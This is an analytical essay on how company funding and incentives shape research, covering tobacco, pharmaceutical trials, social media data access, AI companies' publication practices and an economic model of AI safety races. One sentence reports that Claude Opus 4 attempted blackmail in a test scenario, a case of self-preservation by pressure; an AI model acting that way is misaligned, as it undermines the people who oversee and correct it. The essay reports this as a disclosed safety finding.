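Companies can also fund good research on other causes of the harm their products do. Tobacco companies promoted work on asbestos and lung cancer, and Coca-Cola has paid for a lot of research on lack of exercise and obesity. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, and the exercise research may be sound, but both lines of research draw attention away from the companies' products.

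In technology, the alternative cause is usually users' behaviour. In 2015, Facebook researchers argued in a study that users were more responsible for polarisation than the platform's algorithm. Google, Facebook and Twitter all later funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false stories. Companies have good reason to favour nudges because nudges leave the design of their products unchanged.

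Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted their 295 papers into five topics to see whether company ties were more common in some than in others. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves behave. In the other three topics, including mental health, the share of papers with ties was about what would be expected by chance. They acknowledged that this pattern does not prove that company money changed what anyone studied.

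This may be partly because outsiders can study users more easily than they can study platforms. For years companies gave researchers some data on what people posted, but very little on what people saw or how the algorithm selected it. More recently they have restricted even the data on posts. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete everything they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

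Data that a company does share can be late or wrong. Facebook set up a data-sharing programme called Social Science One after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. Researchers waited almost two years for the data, and had already written several papers when it emerged that the dataset left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. Nothing indicates that this was deliberate, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against.

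Selective access to data can also rule out a finding in advance, however good the research is. Meta agreed to give four academic labs data on its teenage users, but barred them from asking which posts those teenagers had seen. Its own researchers had already studied this and found that posts close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

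### How much sponsorship matters in medicine

The tobacco industry is the usual example of corrupted science. David Michaels, a professor of public health, described it at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023). When studies began to link smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton advised cigarette companies on how to make the evidence seem uncertain. An industry memo included the line "doubt is our product". The companies sent doctors a newsletter with articles such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely than others to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

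Tobacco is an extreme case because the companies set out to mislead people about a product that kills many of its regular users. Medicines are a better comparison for AI because they have large benefits as well as risks, and their makers employ many honest scientists.

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a ratio of 1 would mean no difference between industry-sponsored studies and the others.

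| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Product appeared effective | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |

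A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would find the same. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The result for harms is the most relevant to safety, but it is based on four papers and is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

A well-known weakness of the review is that companies may pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would make sponsored trials look better even if everybody was scrupulous. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth, for example, made the antidepressant Effexor and paid for fourteen trials against its rival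 Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

In a study of antidepressant and antipsychotic trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of the gap arose because sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, and the gap shrank when unpublished trials were included. There was little sign that sponsors had designed their trials differently, at least in observable features such as length, dosage and type of patient.

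How much control the company has may also matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those funded partly by industry. These heavily cited trials may be more likely than most to report positive results, and the comparison did not account for differences between the drugs tested.

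Some studies have not found larger benefits in industry-funded research. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, an analysis of heart disease trials, found essentially no link between industry funding and the size of the reported benefit, but only 12% of its trials lacked industry money, which left few for comparison. In animal research on statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that sponsored studies reported smaller benefits. Even so, 18 of 19 sponsored papers drew conclusions in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, though the difference could be chance. Companies might report smaller benefits at this stage because they need accurate results to decide whether to fund expensive human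 trials.

### Direct evidence from AI

The direct evidence about AI companies is about what they let people publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher doubted that Google would release its work on the transformer today.

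Much of this is ordinary commercial secrecy. Delaying a paper on a faster way to train models by six months slows research somewhat, but it doesn't hide a danger from the public. Other reported decisions affect findings more directly. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting its own reputation therefore can't have been its only motive, but the public lost information about flaws in both companies' products. All three articles retell the same newspaper report, which relied on accounts from current and former researchers.

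Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after refusing to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* says she was fired, while Google maintained that she had resigned. Secrecy seems to have spread since then. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that AI companies now withhold research they might once have shared.

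Companies can also limit what outsiders publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were concerned that findings might reveal trade secrets. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story. A company that can remove trade secrets from a report could also remove embarrassing findings, and readers would have trouble telling which it had removed.

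There is decent evidence that AI companies withhold research and try to control some of what outsiders publish about them. The evidence that company money makes academic findings about AI more favourable is weaker, and rests here on analogy with medicine and tobacco. The same is true of industrial selection, in which companies choose academics whose methods are unlikely to detect problems. Companies could easily do this, but nothing in the DeepMind or Reuters reports shows that they do.

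Applying Cochrane's 27% to AI would be guesswork, because AI research differs from medicine in ways that could make bias either greater or smaller. Drug trials use fairly standard measures of success, and leading medical journals require researchers to register them in advance. AI researchers have more freedom to choose a test that suits them, which ought to leave more room for bias. But an independent group that doubts a drug trial may need years and millions of dollars to repeat it, whereas anyone with an account can start testing a released chatbot immediately. Such testing is much better at catching false answers than at checking anything that depends on training data, unreleased models or records of how customers use the product.

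### Unwelcome findings and better resources

Companies do sometimes publish findings that hurt them. Of the 303 highly cited trials that industry alone funded, 24 did not favour the sponsor's product. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a test scenario.

These disclosures are valuable, and they are evidence that companies don't suppress everything awkward, but they don't show what remains undisclosed. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* distinguishes problems that a company knows how to fix, or whose cost it can survive, such as a product recall, from problems with no profitable remedy. Asbestos manufacturers and Exxon discovered problems of the second kind with their products and kept quiet for decades. An AI company that reports a fault along with its solution may even gain a reputation for care. It would find honesty much harder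 if it had evidence that its main product could not be made safe, and its milder disclosures are a poor guide to how it would behave then.

The other objection is that sponsored research may look better because it is better. Companies can afford larger samples and more staff, and they can run some experiments that no one else can, such as Facebook's voting experiment on 61 million people. Cochrane's figures give the objection some support, since sponsored trials were more likely to have satisfactory blinding, meaning that patients or doctors did not know who got which treatment.

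However, better resources cannot explain Oostrom's results, because she found the effect even when she compared only industry-funded trials, all of which presumably had plenty of money. Good methods also cannot explain why two rival companies' trials of the same two drugs can each favour the sponsor's drug, or why sponsored papers' conclusions were less likely to match their results. In Holman and Bruner's account, generous funding spreads the bias by letting the favoured researchers run more trials and train more students. Funding can also help to correct the bias. Many company-funded researchers played leading roles in the trial that exposed the heart drugs.

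Michaels wants companies to pay for research without controlling it. His model is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry.

Registering studies in advance may help too, since it leaves a record of the ones that are never published. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration, although other rules and habits were changing at the same time. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* argues that registration would probably help less with technology companies, because they can examine their own data privately and then register only the studies they expect to go well. It suggests that governments could make companies disclose what experiments they run on users, even if the results stay private. Requiring companies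 to publish the results as well would tell the public more, but it might discourage them from doing the research.

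## What companies and universities choose to study

A company can influence science by influencing which studies people do, even if it doesn't change any study's result. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, fossil-fuel companies sponsored work on carbon footprints, and firearm lobbies have emphasised mental health rather than access to guns. Even if honest researchers answered questions about carbon footprints and mental health correctly, the public could still know too little about oil and guns.

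Biased results are easier to detect than a biased choice of what to study. Oostrom could compare trials of the same two drugs that had different funders, but no one can make such a comparison with a study that was never done. Researchers therefore count papers by topic and compare the counts for different groups of authors. A difference may have a cause other than bias, such as which group has access to the data.

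The social media research that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined included nearly twice as many papers on why users share misinformation as on how platforms behave. Company ties were common among the papers on sharing and rare among those on platforms. Papers on platforms drew more citations each, but there were so many more papers on sharing that the topic received a similar total and considerably more public attention. If companies funded the extra papers, they drew attention to a question that was convenient for them without biasing any answers.

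### What AI companies publish on safety

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed count for AI. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched a public database for papers that mentioned terms such as "language model" or "GPT", and added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The peer-reviewed version, published in IEEE Access in 2026, uses the same papers.

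To find safety research, the researchers first narrowed the papers to those with a word such as "risk", "bias" or "testing" in the title or abstract, about half of the total. An OpenAI model then classified 1,178 of these as being about safety or reliability. A model also put each paper into one of eight categories, again from the title and abstract alone. When a paper came from several institutions, each got credit in proportion to its number of authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

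Safety made up a larger share of the companies' research (16%) than of the universities' (12%). The companies concentrated on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and on testing, most of which happens before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

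Few papers studied AI systems in everyday use. In a separate keyword search of all the papers, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers touched on the risky uses and problems in this table. The last two columns adjust for the universities' larger output.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
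| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Strauss and his co-authors wrote that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployed systems. The table supports this, but it shows nearly as much neglect by universities. The companies were well behind in medicine and misinformation, level on several other topics, and ahead on accuracy, where they published at twice the universities' rate. That fits a commercial motive, since customers who keep getting false answers may leave. But no paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form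 with them. Universities don't sell chatbots, so protecting sales can't explain why they didn't study these topics.

These counts are rough. The word "financial" is enough to put a paper in the finance row, and only 18% of the papers in that row counted as safety research. The study also leaves out system cards, the reports companies publish alongside new models, which sometimes discuss persuasion and other risks of use. Its finding of little company research on AI agents is probably out of date. All four authors belong to the AI Disclosures Project, which gives them some stake in finding that outsiders need more data from companies.

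An earlier comparison seems to contradict the finding that companies devote more of their research to safety. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) examined 519 firms that held an AI patent and had published AI research between 2010 and 2022. Only 34.5% had published anything on "responsible AI", meaning the ethical and social implications of the technology. This work made up a smaller share of AI research at the 100 leading firms than at the 100 leading universities, although IBM, Google and Microsoft matched elite universities.

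The two studies reach different results mostly because they count different things. Ahmed and his co-authors trained their classifier on papers from three conferences about AI ethics and society, so it probably missed a lot of alignment research. The big AI companies seem to publish plenty about controlling their models and less about moral and environmental consequences. Their ethics papers can be very good, or at least very widely read. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from those three conferences had an author from industry.

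Ahmed and colleagues also found that companies' patents rarely cite responsible AI research. This might mean that the research has little effect on products, although a company can make its chatbot less biased without patenting anything.

Company priorities have also changed along with the rest of the field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while research on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. Some of the yearly shares are based on fewer than 50 papers, but the change is large, and it followed the spread of chat models. Companies may have led the field toward these topics, or everyone may have responded to the same new technology.

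### Company money at the leading conferences

Papers acknowledge their funders, so company funding can be measured more directly. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and the method misses free computing and access to models. Even so, public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022, five times as many as companies.

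Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, versus 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. According to the study, 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups, but this comparison is unfair to large groups of papers.

Gnewuch and Ruas calculated the percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each. It was 570 for the 4,801 company-funded papers and 893 for the 25,190 papers with other funding. Because an h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, this method tends to favor the smaller group, in this case the company-funded papers. The medians are a better guide, and they suggest a twofold advantage for company-funded papers.

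Citations measure attention rather than quality. Thousands of researchers cite Meta's paper on PyTorch because they use the software. Companies also hire well-known academics, whose papers would attract citations wherever they worked.

The evidence that company-funded research is inward-looking is weak. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average across the three groups. But the bias towards citing their own group was larger among publicly funded and unfunded papers, so the phrase "greater insularity" in the study's title is misleading. Company-funded papers also cited newer work, but the difference was tiny. The average paper they cited was 4.8 years old, compared with 4.9 years for research with other funding and 5.1 for research with none.

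The data end in 2022, so they cover almost no research since ChatGPT's release, and they exclude NeurIPS. In the period covered, company-funded work got more attention than its volume would suggest. This could influence which topics other researchers choose, because people often find research questions in the papers they read, but Gnewuch and Ruas did not test this.

### What universities reward

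Academics have their own reasons to avoid useful questions. A hiring committee can count an applicant's papers in a minute, but may need weeks to find out whether the results are right. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewards for measurable tasks can draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies this argument to science, where researchers may work on whatever gets papers accepted and neglect the difficult work of checking results.

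Rewarding researchers for publishing more can change a whole field over time. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) describes a model in which groups with long publication lists win more funding and train more of the next generation. Careful methods take time, so the groups that use them publish less and gradually disappear. This process resembles industrial selection but doesn't require company funding.

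It is less clear that individual AI academics are writing more. Chen, Duan and colleagues calculated in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) that output per AI faculty member had doubled in a decade to more than 4.5 papers a year. But Li, Niu and colleagues found in *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) that nearly all the growth in computer science papers since 2010 came from an increase in the number of authors.

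Both can be true because teams have grown. Li and his co-authors divided credit for each paper equally among its authors, and the average team in their data grew from 2.6 people to 4.8. A professor can therefore be an author on more papers without doing more work. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) reports that one person was an author on 42 submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, while nobody was first author on more than seven. There are also signs of rising pressure. People who published in both 2021 and 2025 increased their average output by 41%, even after credit is divided among co-authors.

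Pressure to publish affects which topics academics choose, because they can turn some questions into papers faster than others. Suppose an assistant professor wants to know whether people who confide in a chatbot become lonelier. She might have to follow them for several years and have only one paper from the study when her university decides on tenure. Testing a released chatbot on a new set of puzzles takes a few months. She may well choose the puzzles, even if she thinks the loneliness question matters more.

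Conferences also favor novel work. Checking whether last year's safety result still holds for this year's models would be useful to the public, but reviewers may not consider it novel. According to Chen and colleagues, AI research now becomes outdated so quickly that a rejected paper may no longer seem new enough by the next deadline.

Benchmark scores have a similar effect in some parts of the field. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight researchers, most of them doctoral students. Those working on language processing felt pressure to compare their results with the best published scores, while those studying privacy, computer systems or how people use computers reported no such pressure. The sample is too small to represent any discipline, but the difference is plausible, and it would give language researchers less incentive to study harms that have no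 agreed score.

The best evidence on grants and careers comes from *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024). Between May 2022 and March 2023, they interviewed 90 academics in the United States, Britain and Australia, all from university research networks labelled as AI. They found that national funders and universities encouraged ties with industry. A researcher's promotion could depend on their ability to arrange partnerships with companies, and a network's funding could depend on having such partnerships. Many of the academics had insecure jobs and expected to move between universities and companies, so they needed to keep up their company contacts.

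Some of the academics had changed their research to suit companies, while others kept their interests but described them differently. One said humanities researchers were "rebranding themselves" as specialists in AI ethics because there was money for it. Another said they would "look more like a traditional humanities scholar" if left to follow their own interests. Several worried more about companies losing interest in their work than interfering with it.

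The interviewees had all joined networks that exist partly to attract outside partners, so they probably felt the pull of industry more than most academics do. Berman and colleagues also don't report how many of them made each point. Still, the interviews show that much of the pressure came from public funders, which wanted research with an "impact" and took this to mean applied work with partners outside the university. More public money would not free researchers from company influence if it came with the same conditions.

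The hope of a company job probably pushes in the same direction, since a doctoral student who wants to work at a frontier company has a good reason to choose a topic that the company hires for. Studies summarised in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) found that AI research was concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies were involved.

Academic pressure can also keep people away from subjects that companies discuss freely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about whether AI systems will take over AI research and improve themselves. Participants at frontier companies said their employers encouraged such conversations. One interviewee said people in universities feared losing funding if they raised the subject. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies depend on investors and have a reason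 to exaggerate what their systems will do. If both accounts are right, universities will tend to underestimate this risk and companies to overestimate how close it is.

### Commercial bias or a division of labour

Strauss and his co-authors blame the shortage of research on deployed systems partly on commercial incentives. Records of how people use a chatbot can reveal bias or manipulation, which companies don't want publicized or used against them in court. They also blame a preoccupation with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), which leads researchers to look for danger in the model rather than in how people use it. This preoccupation is not a profit motive, and anyone who takes those threats seriously will think the emphasis on alignment is good judgement.

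On a more charitable reading, companies and universities each study what they are best placed to study. Only the company that built a model can test it before release or change how it is trained. Some faults, such as toxic language, may only become apparent in models too large for a university to build. Universities have doctors, lawyers and social scientists, who are better placed to judge what happens when a hospital starts using AI. The company may not know how the hospital uses its model.

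Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities cannot compete with companies at the frontier. They recommend that universities concentrate on judging the quality of research, checking where results come from and acting as a counterweight to private interests.

This explains the companies' interest in alignment quite well, but not the shortage of published work on deployed systems. Companies have the best data on those too, so if everyone studied what they were best placed to study, companies would publish a great deal about how their products affect users.

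Part of the explanation is surely that companies study this in private, because they want to fix problems without exposing customers' conversations. But privacy does not rule out publication, since Anthropic has published research using Clio, a tool it built to analyse conversations while protecting users' privacy. University researchers, who are supposed to check companies' work, cannot easily fill the gap either. Chesterman and Loy themselves say that academics have growing difficulty examining or reproducing closed models.

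To distinguish commercial bias from a simple division of labour, one can compare topics on which companies have equally good data but different commercial interests. Chat records contain evidence of both invented facts and unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. Fixing invented facts makes the product easier to sell, but reducing attachment might make people use it less. A simple division of labour gives companies no reason to neglect attachment. In Strauss's counts, companies published four times as many papers on accuracy as on all effects on behaviour, while universities published less than twice as many. This is only slight evidence of commercial bias, because the numbers are small and accuracy is easier to measure.

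Non-profit laboratories that train large models would be another useful comparison, since they have full access to their models without the same need to sell them. If their researchers also concentrated on alignment and testing, commercial bias would be a less likely explanation. A study could also follow academics before and after they accept company grants, and compare them with similar academics who don't. Grants that provide only money would be best for this, because access to a new model could be enough to make a researcher change topic.

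A list of all the studies that companies started, including those they never published, would be even more revealing. It would show whether companies never studied attachment to chatbots or studied it and withheld the results.

Strauss and colleagues propose giving vetted academics limited samples of privacy-protected usage records, with deeper access for accredited auditors and legal protection for companies that take part. This could also help show why academics publish mostly about benchmarks. If they then produced many more studies of deployed systems, lack of data had probably been holding them back. If little changed, the likelier cause would be how universities hire and promote people.

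## Whether the pursuit of profit conflicts with safety

AI companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that drive customers away, but less reason to protect people who aren't customers. Many critics think that this gap, together with competition, leads companies to spend too little on safety even when their staff are decent and careful. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, disagrees. In September 2026 he called the choice between safety and technological leadership a false one, according to a Chinese account of a podcast interview, 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026).

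The critics' argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Much of the harm from AI accidents and misuse falls on people outside the company.
2. Preventing that harm costs the company time and money.
3. When one company delays a product, its rivals gain.
4. Customers and investors cannot easily observe how safe a company is, so they reward it little for being safer.
5. Therefore companies invest less in safety than would be best for society.

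A company could spend billions of dollars on safety and still spend too little if another billion would have prevented more than a billion dollars' worth of harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has a new model ready but could test it for a few more months. The delay would cost the company $1 billion. It would also cut the chance of a serious accident, one that does $200 billion of damage, from 2% to 1%. (The figures are invented.)

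Extra testing that cuts the chance of a $200 billion loss by one percentage point is worth $2 billion to society in expectation. That is more than the cost of the delay, even if the company's whole $1 billion counts as a loss to society. But the company compares the $1 billion with its own possible losses. If it can lose at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, the testing is worth only $0.5 billion to it, so it releases the model. It would wait if it stood to lose $120 billion, because the testing would then be worth $1.2 billion, but a rival close behind could reverse that decision by raising the cost of delay to, say, $1.5 billion.

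| Whose losses count | Loss in an accident | Value of waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | $200 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | Wait |
| Company with little to lose | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | Release |
| Company with more to lose | $120 billion | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | Wait |
| The same company with a close rival | $120 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | Release |

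When a delay costs $1 billion, the company waits only if an accident would cost it more than $100 billion. A manager who follows this rule is doing what her shareholders pay her to do, and may be neither reckless nor dishonest.

### How much of the harm reaches the company

A large accident would hurt the company that caused it, and probably its competitors too. In October 2026, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares that an accident at any frontier company could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry, public backlash" and new regulation, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

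Frontier companies can also lose much more than $50 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. A company worth a trillion dollars could pay the full cost of the $200 billion accident, which would seem to give it every reason to prevent one.

But the trillion-dollar company's decision depends on what it expects to pay. Victims may not know whose model harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. If the company expects them to recover a quarter of their losses, it expects to pay $50 billion and makes the same choice as the company in the second row of the table. An accident could also cause more damage than the company can pay for, and the excess costs its shareholders nothing. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

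The harm an accident would do to competitors also gives a company little reason to be more careful. Suppose there are five similar companies, and an accident at any one of them would cost each of them $30 billion in lost business. A company deciding whether to wait would count its own $30 billion loss but have no financial reason to count the $120 billion lost by the others. The shared damage does give each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful.

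AI executives have a serious personal reason to avoid the worst catastrophes, which could kill them and their families, but this hasn't kept them out of the business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Someone can hold that view and still build AI if they think others will build it anyway, and less carefully.

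A prospectus is meant to inform investors of what could hurt their investment, so Anthropic described even harm to humanity partly as a threat to its own business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus contained little about risks to everyone else, and called for a second kind of prospectus, which securities law doesn't require. The complaint is fairer as a criticism of prospectuses than of Anthropic, but it illustrates the first premise, because the people legally entitled to this long list of risks are those who can choose whether to buy the shares.

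### What safety costs

Huang answers the second premise by arguing that safety is part of the product. He told the journalist Ezra Klein in an interview that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, and that safety testing and alignment are progress in AI (董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* gives his remarks in Chinese). The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together* (2026) reported that he also rejects the idea that developers must slow down to be safe.

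A good deal of safety work also helps companies make money. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files is a bad product, so an engineer who fixes it improves both safety and sales. Work that makes a model follow instructions is worth money to almost everyone who uses the model.

Huang's own figures suggest that work on safety and work on capability only partly overlap, though. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into checking that a design works and 20% into the design itself. Most AI companies, he said, put 80% into making their models more capable. Dina (2026) reported in *Don't ship the product* that Huang expects this balance to flip and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. Companies would not need to shift their effort this way if making models more capable also made them safe.

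Nvidia also has an unusually strong commercial reason to check its work, because it cannot change a chip's design after selling it and the buyer is likely to notice a fault. An AI company has a weaker reason, since it can change a model after release and some of the most dangerous faults may never affect a paying customer.

Anthropic delayed the main training of a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company told investors that such measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. The delay protected the public, because a stolen model could be dangerous, but it also protected one of the company's most valuable assets. It is therefore good evidence that safety takes time, but weaker evidence that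 Anthropic will give up money to protect the public.

The general warnings in the prospectus are weaker evidence than the delay. Lawyers include almost anything that might go wrong, because investors can sue over a risk that a company left out. Even so, these lawyers thought a conflict between safety and growth was plausible enough to mention. Anthropic also acknowledged that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safeguards (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

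### What rivals gain from a delay

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in 2026 saying that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. When Klein raised this with Huang, he rejected it. Huang said that nobody was pushing the companies to release untested products, and his answer for a company whose product wasn't ready was simply "don't ship the product."

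Anthropic, at least, could afford to wait for a while, even if the delay cost it $1 billion. It had raised $141 billion and spent little of it, by Mowshowitz's account, and it had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's spending commitments put it under pressure to keep growing. Mills reported that some of its contracts for computing power require minimum payments regardless of customer demand, and that a missed payment could trigger defaults elsewhere. By the time its shares started trading, the company had committed to $900.9 billion of infrastructure spending, according to a later EconoTimes story. Its revenue over nine months was $33.2 billion, though the payments are spread over many years. Mowshowitz reported that revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by the company's standards, and attributed this partly to its models having fallen behind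 in practical quality.

Anthropic's plan for developing new models seems to give it another reason to avoid delay. It intends its models to do more and more of the work of building their successors, and according to Mowshowitz's summary, it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If a better model speeds up the development of the next one, a small lead could grow. Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

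The letter is probably right about the pressure, because its signatories know more about conditions inside the companies than Huang does. Huang also has a financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to the companies that are competing with one another. Still, the signatories' word does not prove that any particular release was rushed.

The money that a delayed company loses to its rivals is mostly a transfer. Suppose $800 million of the $1 billion in the worked example is profit on customers who go to a competitor. The competitor gains about what the company loses, and the customers get a similar product, so society loses little of that $800 million. The other $200 million might be a real cost to society, such as idle staff and chips, or work that customers could not do because no rival's model was good enough.

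On those figures, the delay costs society $200 million and has an expected benefit of $2 billion. It costs the company $1 billion and has an expected benefit of $0.5 billion, because the company's loss is capped at $50 billion. Competition therefore makes caution far more expensive for each company than for society as a whole. If a rule made all the companies wait, they would lose few customers to one another, and most of the private cost would disappear.

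The exception is when customers move to a company with weaker safeguards, which shifts the risk of an accident to that company and may increase it. Amodei used a version of this argument in a September 2026 essay, writing that a company that refuses to build AI may leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The argument could be correct in a given case, but every company in a race can make it about its rivals, and not all of them can be right.

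### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams would cut their precautions if the first to build a very powerful AI won everything. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random from the range between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

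The maximum *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If it is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. The last variable is enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

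Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

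In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety. With full enmity and *μ* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%, rising to 80% with five teams.

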